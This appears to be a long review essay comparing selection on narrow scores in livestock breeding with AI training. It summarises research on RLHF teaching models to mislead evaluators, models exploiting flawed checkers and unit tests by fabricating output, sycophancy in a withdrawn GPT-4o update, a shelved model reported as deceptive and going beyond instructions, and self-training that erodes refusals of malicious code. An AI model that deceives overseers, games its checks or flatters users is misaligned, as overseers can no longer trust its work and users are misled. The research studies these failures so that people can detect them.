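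These figures don't show why a model guessed or abstained. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra differ in pretraining data, size, post-training and instructions, and the scores don't show what rewards either company used. Argon might abstain because Google rewarded abstaining, or because some other part of its training preserved an existing tendency to abstain. To find out, researchers would need to test the same model before and after each stage of training, and to repeat a stage with a different reward while keeping everything else the same. Shi and colleagues and Damani and colleagues did this with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Companies could run the same comparison on their largest models, where the size of the effect matters most.

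## Approval and flawed tests: effects on honesty

A right-or-wrong reward can encourage guessing, but a wrong answer earns nothing if the answer key is accurate. Many scorers make mistakes, though. A hurried rater may approve a wrong answer that sounds right, or unit tests may pass a broken program. A model can then raise its score with answers that only look right, and training reinforces those answers.

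### Persuasive wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both tasks had reliable answers, so Wen and colleagues could compare what people approved with what was correct.

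The experiments on questions used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem. This rule imitated the student evaluators, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

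After training, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The last column gives the share of answers that evaluators approved on problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
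|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the accuracy of the models' answers barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

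Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people don't explain the increase. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

The question-answering model invented evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical, and some of the model's arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the evidence was more convincing and the arguments more consistent. The generated programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program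 for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues chose the rewards and the time limits, and they deliberately used a weak reward for programs. They never told the models to mislead anyone or trained them on examples of misleading answers, but the training still produced that behaviour.

The results show that people were misled, but not that the model was dishonest, since a persuasive wrong answer may be a sincere mistake. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. Either the probe failed to detect the model's knowledge of its errors, or the model did not know about them.

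### The same tasks with an accurate score

The formula for ideal reinforcement learning shows why it matters whether misleading answers can earn the reward. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, 40% are plainly wrong and 20% are wrong but persuasive. Evaluators approve 80% of the right answers and of the persuasive wrong ones, but only 20% of the plainly wrong ones. The table gives the ideal result of one round of training with β = 0.5.

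| | Before | Reward for approval | Reward for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40% | 56% | 83% |
| Plainly wrong answers | 40% | 17% | 11% |
| Persuasive wrong answers | 20% | 28% | 6% |
| Share of wrong answers that evaluators approve | 40% | 57% | 40% |

In this example, training on approval makes the model more accurate, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would see progress. But the remaining errors become harder to catch. A reward for correctness gives zero to persuasive and unpersuasive wrong answers alike, so persuasive errors become rarer without becoming a larger share of the errors.

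For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness and tested them on 160 of the original 250 problems for each task. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. The students judging programs became better calibrated. On the passages, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing because the training had not rewarded the arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

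So most of the damage in this experiment came from rewards that misleading answers could win. Honesty could still decline when a score is accurate but narrow. For example, a correct choice defended with an invented quotation earns the full reward for correctness. Wen and colleagues' measures don't show whether such inventions became more common.

The evidence for that second kind of loss is limited and mostly indirect. Damani and colleagues' model came to claim near-total certainty after training on right-or-wrong rewards, and many of the correct solutions in Zhang's loop contained faulty reasoning. But neither experiment tested whether the model made claims despite having information against them, so these failures may reflect poor calibration and poor reasoning instead of dishonesty. Wen and colleagues' follow-up is more direct and found little harm, but it covers only two tasks and small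 models.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

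OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

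A numerical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 less than a frank one on the primary signal but 0.5 more on users' ratings, and the two weights add up to one. With 20% of the weight on ratings, the flattering reply scores 0.06 lower overall. With 40%, it scores 0.08 higher. The two replies score equally at about 29%. Dairy breeders protected fertility by adding it to the score, but adding a signal can do harm if it favours a fault that the existing signals discourage.

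The update passed most of its checks:

- Tests on fixed sets of questions, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, which compare versions of a model on a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

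The company released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were not an independent check, because their measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had just become part of the reward. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test too.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems such as deception and hallucination. Until then, it had used its deception and hallucination tests mostly to track progress.

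The OpenAI case is strong evidence that a large company can release a model with a serious behavioural fault that its main tests missed, but weaker evidence about what caused the fault. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the new signal while keeping the other changes. It also didn't report how often the model endorsed claims it would have rejected if asked neutrally, which would be the clearest test of honesty. Other qualities may not have suffered, since Sahoo's small model stayed about as well calibrated after being rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers.

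### Random and systematic errors in a checker

Automatic checks remove the risk that a human judge is fooled, but they also make errors. Unit tests miss bugs, and programs that compare answers can reject a correct answer because of its format. These errors do more harm when the model can learn to exploit them.

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 20% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 20% of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap is 0.6 instead of 1, so the push toward right answers is weaker but still points the right way. In general the gap is

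$$1 - \text{rate of wrongful acceptance} - \text{rate of wrongful rejection},$$

and in theory a model can still learn the task perfectly as long as this is above zero.

A checker's systematic errors depend on what the answer contains, so a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built different errors into a checker for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Both got about 20% of answers right before training and about 90% after training with a perfect checker.

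| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

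The two trigger words had different effects because the models used them differently. They put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound working. Soon almost every answer earned the reward, which left no difference in reward to learn from, as in Arora and colleagues' mazes. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like a program, then presented an arbitrary number as its output. The checker rewarded only the word, but training also reinforced the invented output that accompanied it, much like a correlated response in breeding. A flawed check can therefore teach a model to fabricate evidence without directly rewarding fabrication.

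To predict the effect of rewarding a phrase, Egashira and colleagues looked at how common it was before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than other answers to the same problem. Rewarding a common phrase made accuracy collapse if the phrase was associated with worse answers, but accuracy usually levelled off if it was associated with better ones. Rare phrases associated with worse answers tended to disappear before they did any harm.

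The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the models' final accuracy. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to answer consistently too high or too low. A checker that rejected every answer in English wrongly rejected nearly all right answers at first, yet the models still improved. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated English words that caused the language-identification program to misclassify its answers.

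Using a perfect checker for one step in ten mostly prevented accuracy from levelling off too early, but preventing the collapse under "python" required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with sound reasoning.

Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced all of these errors, and the task was simple arithmetic. Real checkers may have several faults that nobody has identified, so a developer would find it harder to predict which ones matter.

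### What the training record can reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in general, a developer can't detect a flawed checker from the record of a training run alone. Two runs can have the same starting model, prompts and checker, but in one every answer the checker accepts is right, while in the other some are wrong. Training responds only to the checker's verdicts, so the answers, scores and changes to the weights follow the same probabilities in both runs. Any alarm based on them is therefore equally likely to go off in either run, and more detailed logs don't help.

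The proof assumes that nobody uses outside knowledge of which answers are correct. A developer who reads a sample of accepted answers, or runs more thorough tests on them, brings in that knowledge. The result therefore supports auditing and doesn't imply that flawed checkers are undetectable.

Moya and colleagues also examined when wrong answers take over. Let G be the right answers, H the wrong answers that the checker accepts and N the rejected ones. For each group, let s be the direction in the network's weights that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In an idealized version of training, q grows exactly when

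$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive when the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over right ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. So once wrong answers are common, they can speed up their own spread. In one simulation, correctness kept improving when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong.

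Moya and colleagues then tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task that required replacing each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. They first trained the model on equal numbers of right answers and copied hints. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

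Right answers and copied hints earned the same reward, so under the ideal formula the ratio between them should have stayed the same, and about half of the accepted answers should still have been right. Shared weights probably explain why this didn't happen. Copying a hint works the same way for every prompt, so practice on one prompt makes copying more likely on all of them, while a right answer requires applying the rules to each prompt separately.

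Moya and colleagues' remedy uses audits that reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. The method lowers the probability of the wrong answers it finds, after removing the part of the adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. The model's answers were correct 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% of the time when a quarter were. This is encouraging for developers who can't check everything, although audits in real use may be less reliable than in this task, where a program can determine whether each answer is correct.

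### Cheating in coding tasks

Models also find hacks that nobody planted in their prompts. Moya and colleagues cite work by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After training with verifiable rewards, the models often listed each example's label instead of giving a rule, and the checker accepted these answers.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), an experiment on how hacking begins and spreads, true performance stopped improving in two models at about the time they began to cheat, and fell in two others. The cheating carried over to HumanEval and LeetCode, sets of programming problems that differ from the training task. It was less common on LeetCode, where the problems are harder and hacking is more difficult.

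Training a model's general character first may not prevent this. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) took versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model, that had received character training based on assigned rules or on values, and trained them on hackable coding tasks. It then tested them on other tasks whose unit tests contradicted the instructions, so a program could pass only by cheating. The character-trained models still learned to hack. The researchers deliberately chose hackable tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would encounter such tasks in ordinary training.

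A more serious concern is that a model that learns to cheat on coding tests might also behave worse in settings unrelated to code. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, examines this possibility. *Countdown-Code* shows a narrower effect. It finds that cheating learned on one task can carry over to HumanEval and LeetCode, which also consist of programming problems, but it doesn't test whether the model becomes less honest in ordinary conversation.

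### GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, and the company had planned to launch the model in October.

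OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in GPT-4o and overrode its testers' vague doubts, whereas it tested GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and acted on the result. Such tests may still miss deception they were not designed to catch, but they gave the company a reason to stop that users' ratings might never have provided.

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly what in the model's training caused the deception. Possible causes include a reward that misleading answers could earn and a side effect of an accurate reward. The case therefore shows that a capable model can deceive and that a developer can detect it, but it isn't evidence that training on a narrow score was responsible.

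## Repeated self-training: effects on refusals, diversity and robustness

Most tests compare a model before and after training. They can show that a property has declined, but not whether it declined steadily, all at once, or only near the end. A few researchers have tested models at intervals during a self-training loop.

### Fewer kinds of solution

Wu and colleagues compared three self-training loops, each of which began by training the model on the solutions supplied with a dataset. In later rounds, one loop trained the model to imitate its own correct answers, another used pairs of right and wrong answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and the third alternated between the two methods. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the share of grade-school word problems solved at the first attempt rose from 61.8% to 68.9% with imitation, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with alternation. Across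 the models and tasks they tried, the gains usually levelled off after four or five rounds.

After every round of self-training, researchers drew 50 answers to each problem and measured how much the wording, equations and overall meaning varied. All three kinds of variety declined in all three loops, among both right and wrong answers.

Part of this loss may come from the sampling. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.75, which makes likely words even more likely to be picked. Suppose a problem has two good solutions, the model prefers one of them 4 to 1, and its first word settles which one it writes. Sampling at 0.75 raises that ratio to the power 1/0.75, which makes it about 6.3 to 1. If the model learns to reproduce its samples each round, the ratio grows to about 12 to 1 in the next round and 27 to 1 in the round after, even though both solutions earn the same reward.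 Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, which applies most directly to the imitation loop.

The narrowing may also be how the score improved. Wu and colleagues collected the test problems that a later model solved and the first-round model had missed, then gave the first-round model up to 64 tries at each. It solved nearly all of them at least once, so the loop had mostly taught the model to choose answers it could already produce. This result is weak evidence for their multiple-choice test, where 64 random guesses among five options would almost certainly include the right one, but better evidence for mathematics.

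### Transfer to algebra

To test robustness, Wu and colleagues gave competition algebra at five levels of difficulty to the models trained on grade-school problems. Algebra accuracy fell over the rounds in the imitation and alternating loops but rose in the DPO loop. All three loops used the same problems and answer key, so the score alone didn't determine whether robustness suffered.

Wu and colleagues argue that even the DPO loop's gain came at the expense of hard problems. Their evidence is a growing gap between the easiest and hardest levels, which they calculate as

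$$\frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}.$$

But this gap can grow while the model improves on both easy and hard problems. If accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the gap would widen from 75% to 80%. A wider gap therefore shows that the gains were uneven, but not that the model got worse at hard problems.

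The result was also different for the much larger LLaMA-2-70B. When Wu and colleagues ran the alternating loop on it, accuracy on the harder problems rose, though the variety of solutions still fell. They suspect that larger models generalize better. However, they used low-rank training for this model and full training for the smaller ones, so the training method may explain the difference instead.

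### Refusals when a model sets its own tasks

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tracked safety during training with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding tasks and then solves them, while a Python program checks the results. The model earns rewards for inventing tasks it can learn from and for solving them correctly. Shao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one general and one for coding, for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they gave the models harmful requests from the HarmBench test. The share of safe responses trended downward during training. The published curves are smoothed, so they don't show how much the results varied between tests.

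Shao and colleagues also tested four finished models that Absolute Zero's developers had released. The first three columns of results give the share of safe responses before and after self-training. The last column gives the share of malicious-code requests that the model refused.

| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Refusals, RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
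| General, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 results got worse. Some of the drops could be due to chance, since the smallest one on HarmBench amounts to 18 of 400 requests. But SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, and every model's safety on it fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points.

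HarmBench's classifier does not count vague or very short answers as harmful, so a response it labels "safe" is not necessarily a refusal. A model that becomes better at writing can therefore score worse without becoming more willing to help. The RedCode-Gen results don't have this problem because they are direct counts of refusals. The two coding models refused 50 and 52 of the 160 RedCode-Gen requests before self-training, and one and eight afterwards.

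Shao and colleagues report that safety declined even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised the general 7B model's HarmBench result from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering most of the drop from 64.0%.

Safety declined similarly in SEAgent, a model that learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks that get harder as it improves. On 140 risky tasks, the rate at which it completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks involving phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots, but each category contained few tasks.

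### Losses without any change to the weights

An agent can also start refusing fewer harmful requests without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through 50 software problems for three rounds and write notes on strategies that had helped. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, compared with 99.4% without them. The rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

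Training didn't change the weights, so forgetting can't explain this loss, and deleting the notes would restore the original agent. Perhaps the notes made each request look like another programming problem. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent kept a record of its past actions and users' ratings for 100 rounds. It behaved safely until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and its safety collapsed. Each test used only ten questions, so the size of the collapse is uncertain, but the agent's logs support this explanation.

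Selection on a narrow score can have the same effect without notes. Shao and colleagues used a search program to find the arrangement of prompts that scored best on coding problems. In the winning arrangement, the model wrote three answers and combined them, tending to favour the most detailed one. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

### Verifiable rewards on existing problems

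Cho and colleagues concluded that training with verifiable rewards (RLVR) maintains safety. They compared six models trained this way with the models they had started from. Five had trained on mathematics and one on code, and three of the six came from other developers. The safety tests were:

- I-BeaverTails, 1,000 varied harmful requests;
- I-CoNa, 178 requests for hate speech;
- I-PhysicalSafety, 100 requests involving physical danger;
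- Q-Harm, 100 harmful questions;
- I-Controversial, 40 prompts on polarizing subjects such as immigration.

One automatic rater scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and HarmBench's classifier labeled each one as harmful or not. Cho and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to reason by imitation. The table gives the average changes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

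| Training | Change in harm score | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) | −3.2 points (−4.1 to −2.3) |
| Imitation | +0.83 (0.78 to 0.87) | +24.8 points (22.7 to 26.7) |

The averages for verifiable rewards combine very different results. Two of the six runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the I-BeaverTails requests before training. Across all five test sets, weighted by size, the rate of harmful answers fell by about 15 percentage points in those two runs and rose by about 2 in the other four. The 32B model that Cho and colleagues trained themselves rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on I-BeaverTails, more than chance is likely to explain. They tested only whether harm had increased on average, so a safety improvement in one starting model could hide a decline in another.

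The comparison with imitation is clearest among the models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. MATH500 and AIME24 are sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Harmful answers, I-BeaverTails | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| Verifiable rewards | 15.7% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| Imitation (OpenThinker) | 27.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| Imitation (s1.1) | 50.3% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

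The model trained on verifiable rewards stayed much safer, but it also learned much less, so the difference in safety may reflect how much each model changed as well as how it was trained. The result was more encouraging for the smaller 7B base model, which had only been pretrained. Training it with verifiable rewards raised its MATH500 score from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its share of harmful answers on I-BeaverTails rose only from 26.1% to 28.2%.

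### How far the results conflict

| | Shao and colleagues (Absolute Zero) | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Qwen2.5 general base and coding models, 7B and 14B | Qwen2.5 base, mathematics and instruction-trained models, 7B and 32B |
| KL penalty | Official Absolute Zero settings | β of 0.0001 or 0.001 in their own runs |
| Length of training | 200 steps in the runs they followed | Early stopping in their own runs |
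| Source of tasks | The model's own coding tasks | Existing mathematics and code problems |
| Safety tests | General harmful requests and requests for malicious code | General harmful requests |

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. Both teams tested the general Qwen2.5-7B base model and used HarmBench's classifier. On this model, Shao and colleagues found that safe responses fell by 4.5 points, and Cho and colleagues found that harmful answers rose by about 2.6 points over the five test sets. Neither change is clearly larger than chance would produce, and the 0-to-4 rater's scores showed no overall increase in harm in Cho and colleagues' test. These results give little reason to think that one kind of training damages this model and the other protects it.

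The largest loss was in refusals to write malicious code. Absolute Zero's models practise writing code, so a request for malware is much more like their training tasks than a request for hate speech is. Cho and colleagues tested one model trained on code, but did not test it on requests for malicious code. This difference in tests could explain much of the apparent conflict.

Early stopping is another plausible explanation. Safety declined gradually in the runs that Shao and colleagues followed, so a shorter run would probably have reduced it less. The KL penalty is a less plausible explanation, because Cho and colleagues set its coefficient β so low that it would have restrained training very little, whatever setting Absolute Zero used.

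The starting model matters too, since a model that already complies with most harmful requests has more room to get better at refusing them than to get worse. A model that invents its own tasks could also drift toward a narrow range of them, which a fixed set of problems prevents. Neither team changed the source of the tasks while keeping the rest of the training the same.

An experiment to settle the question would start from a base model and an instruction-trained version of it. Researchers would train some copies of each on coding tasks the model generates itself and others on existing coding problems, with and without a substantial KL penalty, and repeat every run several times. They would run both teams' safety tests on every copy every ten training steps, without stopping the training early. Comparing copies at equal levels of coding ability would show whether one method is safer or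 only seems safer because the model has learned less. The tests should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise appear perfectly safe.

### Why a model's own answers cause less forgetting

There is good reason to expect reinforcement learning to do less damage than imitation. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on language models and robot-control models. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the trained model had moved from the original, measured by the KL divergence between their outputs on the new task.

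Many different models can solve the same task, and some are much closer to the original than others. Suppose that a model solves a problem by method A 20% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Let q be the output probabilities of a new model that is always right. Its distance from the original is

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{original}) = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{original's right answers}) + \ln\frac{1}{P(\text{right})},$$

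where the "original's right answers" are its probabilities after removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest. The last term is fixed by the original's success rate of 25%, so it equals ln 4, or about 1.39. The other term is zero only if the new model uses A and B in their original ratio of 4 to 1. That is the closest model that always succeeds.

A model trained to imitate a textbook that always uses B could also reach 100%, but its distance from the original model would be ln 20, or about 3.00. Imitation pulls the model toward its examples, even ones it was unlikely to write. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already produces, and under the ideal formula, the probabilities of equally rewarded answers keep their original ratio. Shenfeld and colleagues call this preference for nearby solutions implicit because it comes from the way the model learns and doesn't require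 a KL penalty.

Both experiments and theory support the argument, but a model that forgets less than it would under imitation can still forget a lot. Absolute Zero uses reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and its models still became less safe. A small KL divergence on mathematics problems also doesn't directly measure changes in how a model responds to harmful requests, which don't appear among those problems.

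Repeating the training weakens the argument further, because each round starts where the last one ended. Even if each round changes the model only slightly, small changes in the same direction add up. Training on the model's own outputs does not always prevent losses either. In Wu and colleagues' imitation loop, the model learned from its own correct answers after the first round, and its accuracy on unfamiliar algebra still fell.

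### A chain of accepted updates that makes a program worse

Many self-training loops accept an update only if the score rises. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that this rule can accept every update while a program's true score declines. Their test counts only the tasks a program solves within a time limit, while its true score also counts tasks it solves later.

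The proof uses 2k tasks and k updates. With k = 3, there are six tasks and four versions of the program. The original program solves all six tasks, but too slowly to earn any points. Each update makes the program solve one more task quickly and get one more task wrong.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
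| Update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The check accepts all three updates because each one raises the measured score by one, even though each also lowers the true score by one. This doesn't require reward hacking, since the program earns every point by solving a task correctly and on time.

Moser and colleagues chose these programs to make the point, so the proof shows that such a chain can exist, but not that a real loop is likely to follow one. An update that sped up one task without breaking another would raise the measured score and leave the true score unchanged. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for routine checks and occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss in this example. They leave open how quickly a program could decline if its updates adapted to the schedule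 of longer tests.

The same work proves more broadly that, if programs can run for any length of time, no automatic check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then fails if the check accepts it and succeeds if the check rejects it. A time limit on programs blocks this construction, because the program can't finish running the check before its own time is up, but it doesn't prevent the decline in the table. The proof doesn't cover checks that consult a person.

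### Convergence without an outside score

Some theoretical results about repetition sound more reassuring. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, studied loops in which the model supplies its own reward. In their version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the model becomes highly confident in its favourite answer, the one it considers most probable. The share of prompts on which the favourite has a probability of at most 1 − δ is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, no more than

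$$\frac{A + B}{\delta\,\gamma\, n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\bigl(1 + (cn)^{1/2}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

- $n$ is the number of training examples per round, and $T$ is the number of rounds.
- $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average of one divided by the favourite's probability, so it equals 5 if the favourite always has a probability of 20%.
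- $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite on any prompt in any round.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest gap, on any prompt in any round, between the logarithms of the favourite's probability and the runner-up's.

The term $B$, which contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the starting model's low confidence matters less over time. Fu and colleagues take this to explain why self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model.

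But the theorem does not require the model's favourite answer to be correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right one 40%. With β = 1, the ideal update multiplies each probability by itself and rescales. The wrong answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The model is now confident, as the theorem predicts, but gives the right answer only 4% of the time. If the favourite had been right, the same process would have improved accuracy. In both cases the variety of answers falls, and calibration depends on whether the model's favourites are nearly always right.

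The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. Training has to be able to reach the best possible model for each update, and both $c$ and $\gamma$ have to stay above zero in every round, which partly assumes the stability that the theorem is meant to explain. For long answers, $c$ can be tiny. If each of 500 words has a probability of 99%, the whole answer has a probability of less than 1%. The theorem doesn't directly cover other self-rewarding systems that have the model grade its answers in words.

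### Measuring drift from the original model

A developer who compares each version only with the one before it can miss a slow change. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures drift from the original version. Its Goal Drift Index combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary and format of answers with changes in their overall distribution. The researchers set an alarm threshold using a small set of answers that people had labelled for drift.

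The experiment used Qwen3-8B on 63 coding tasks, 63 mathematics problems and 63 questions about common misconceptions, for up to 20 cycles each. Average quality rose by 18.3% on code, 16.8% on mathematics and 3.8% on truthfulness. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.36 in each area, below the threshold of 0.44.

The model also had to obey explicit rules. It broke none in code or mathematics, but broke rules 170 times on the truthfulness questions, including 91 cases of fabrication and 48 of overconfidence. The rules differed between tasks, and those for code covered things like valid syntax, which a program can easily check. The counts therefore don't show that honesty is less at risk in code and mathematics.

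The procedure appears to change only the prompts, although it is described as self-improvement. After each cycle, the system writes a new prompt in which it points out problems with the last answer, and Sahoo and colleagues describe no update to the network's weights. Their results are therefore more relevant to agents that accumulate notes than to self-training loops.

The experiment also lacks a version without the safeguards, so it can't show that they limited the drift. The system stops when drift passes the threshold, which helps keep the averages below it. The share of tasks that converged is also unclear, because it is reported as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

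A drift index also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Replacing a false answer with a true one counts as drift in meaning, but the index may barely change if a model keeps its wording and starts helping with a few dangerous requests. Shao and colleagues' tests, which they ran every ten steps, were more informative about safety because they measured the behaviour directly.

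## What the breeding and AI cases share and where they differ

The table lists the main cases. The third column gives a property that the score left out, even if someone tested it separately.

| Case | Score | Property outside the score | Change | Who noticed | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois corn | Protein or oil content | Starch | Fell in the high strains | The researchers running the experiment | Reversing the selection |
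| Broilers | Mainly body weight | Sound legs | Worsened | Farmers, vets and scientists | Scoring legs too, in one company's lines |
| Dairy cows | Milk | Fertility | Fell | Breeders and farmers | Better management, then a fertility score; partial recovery |
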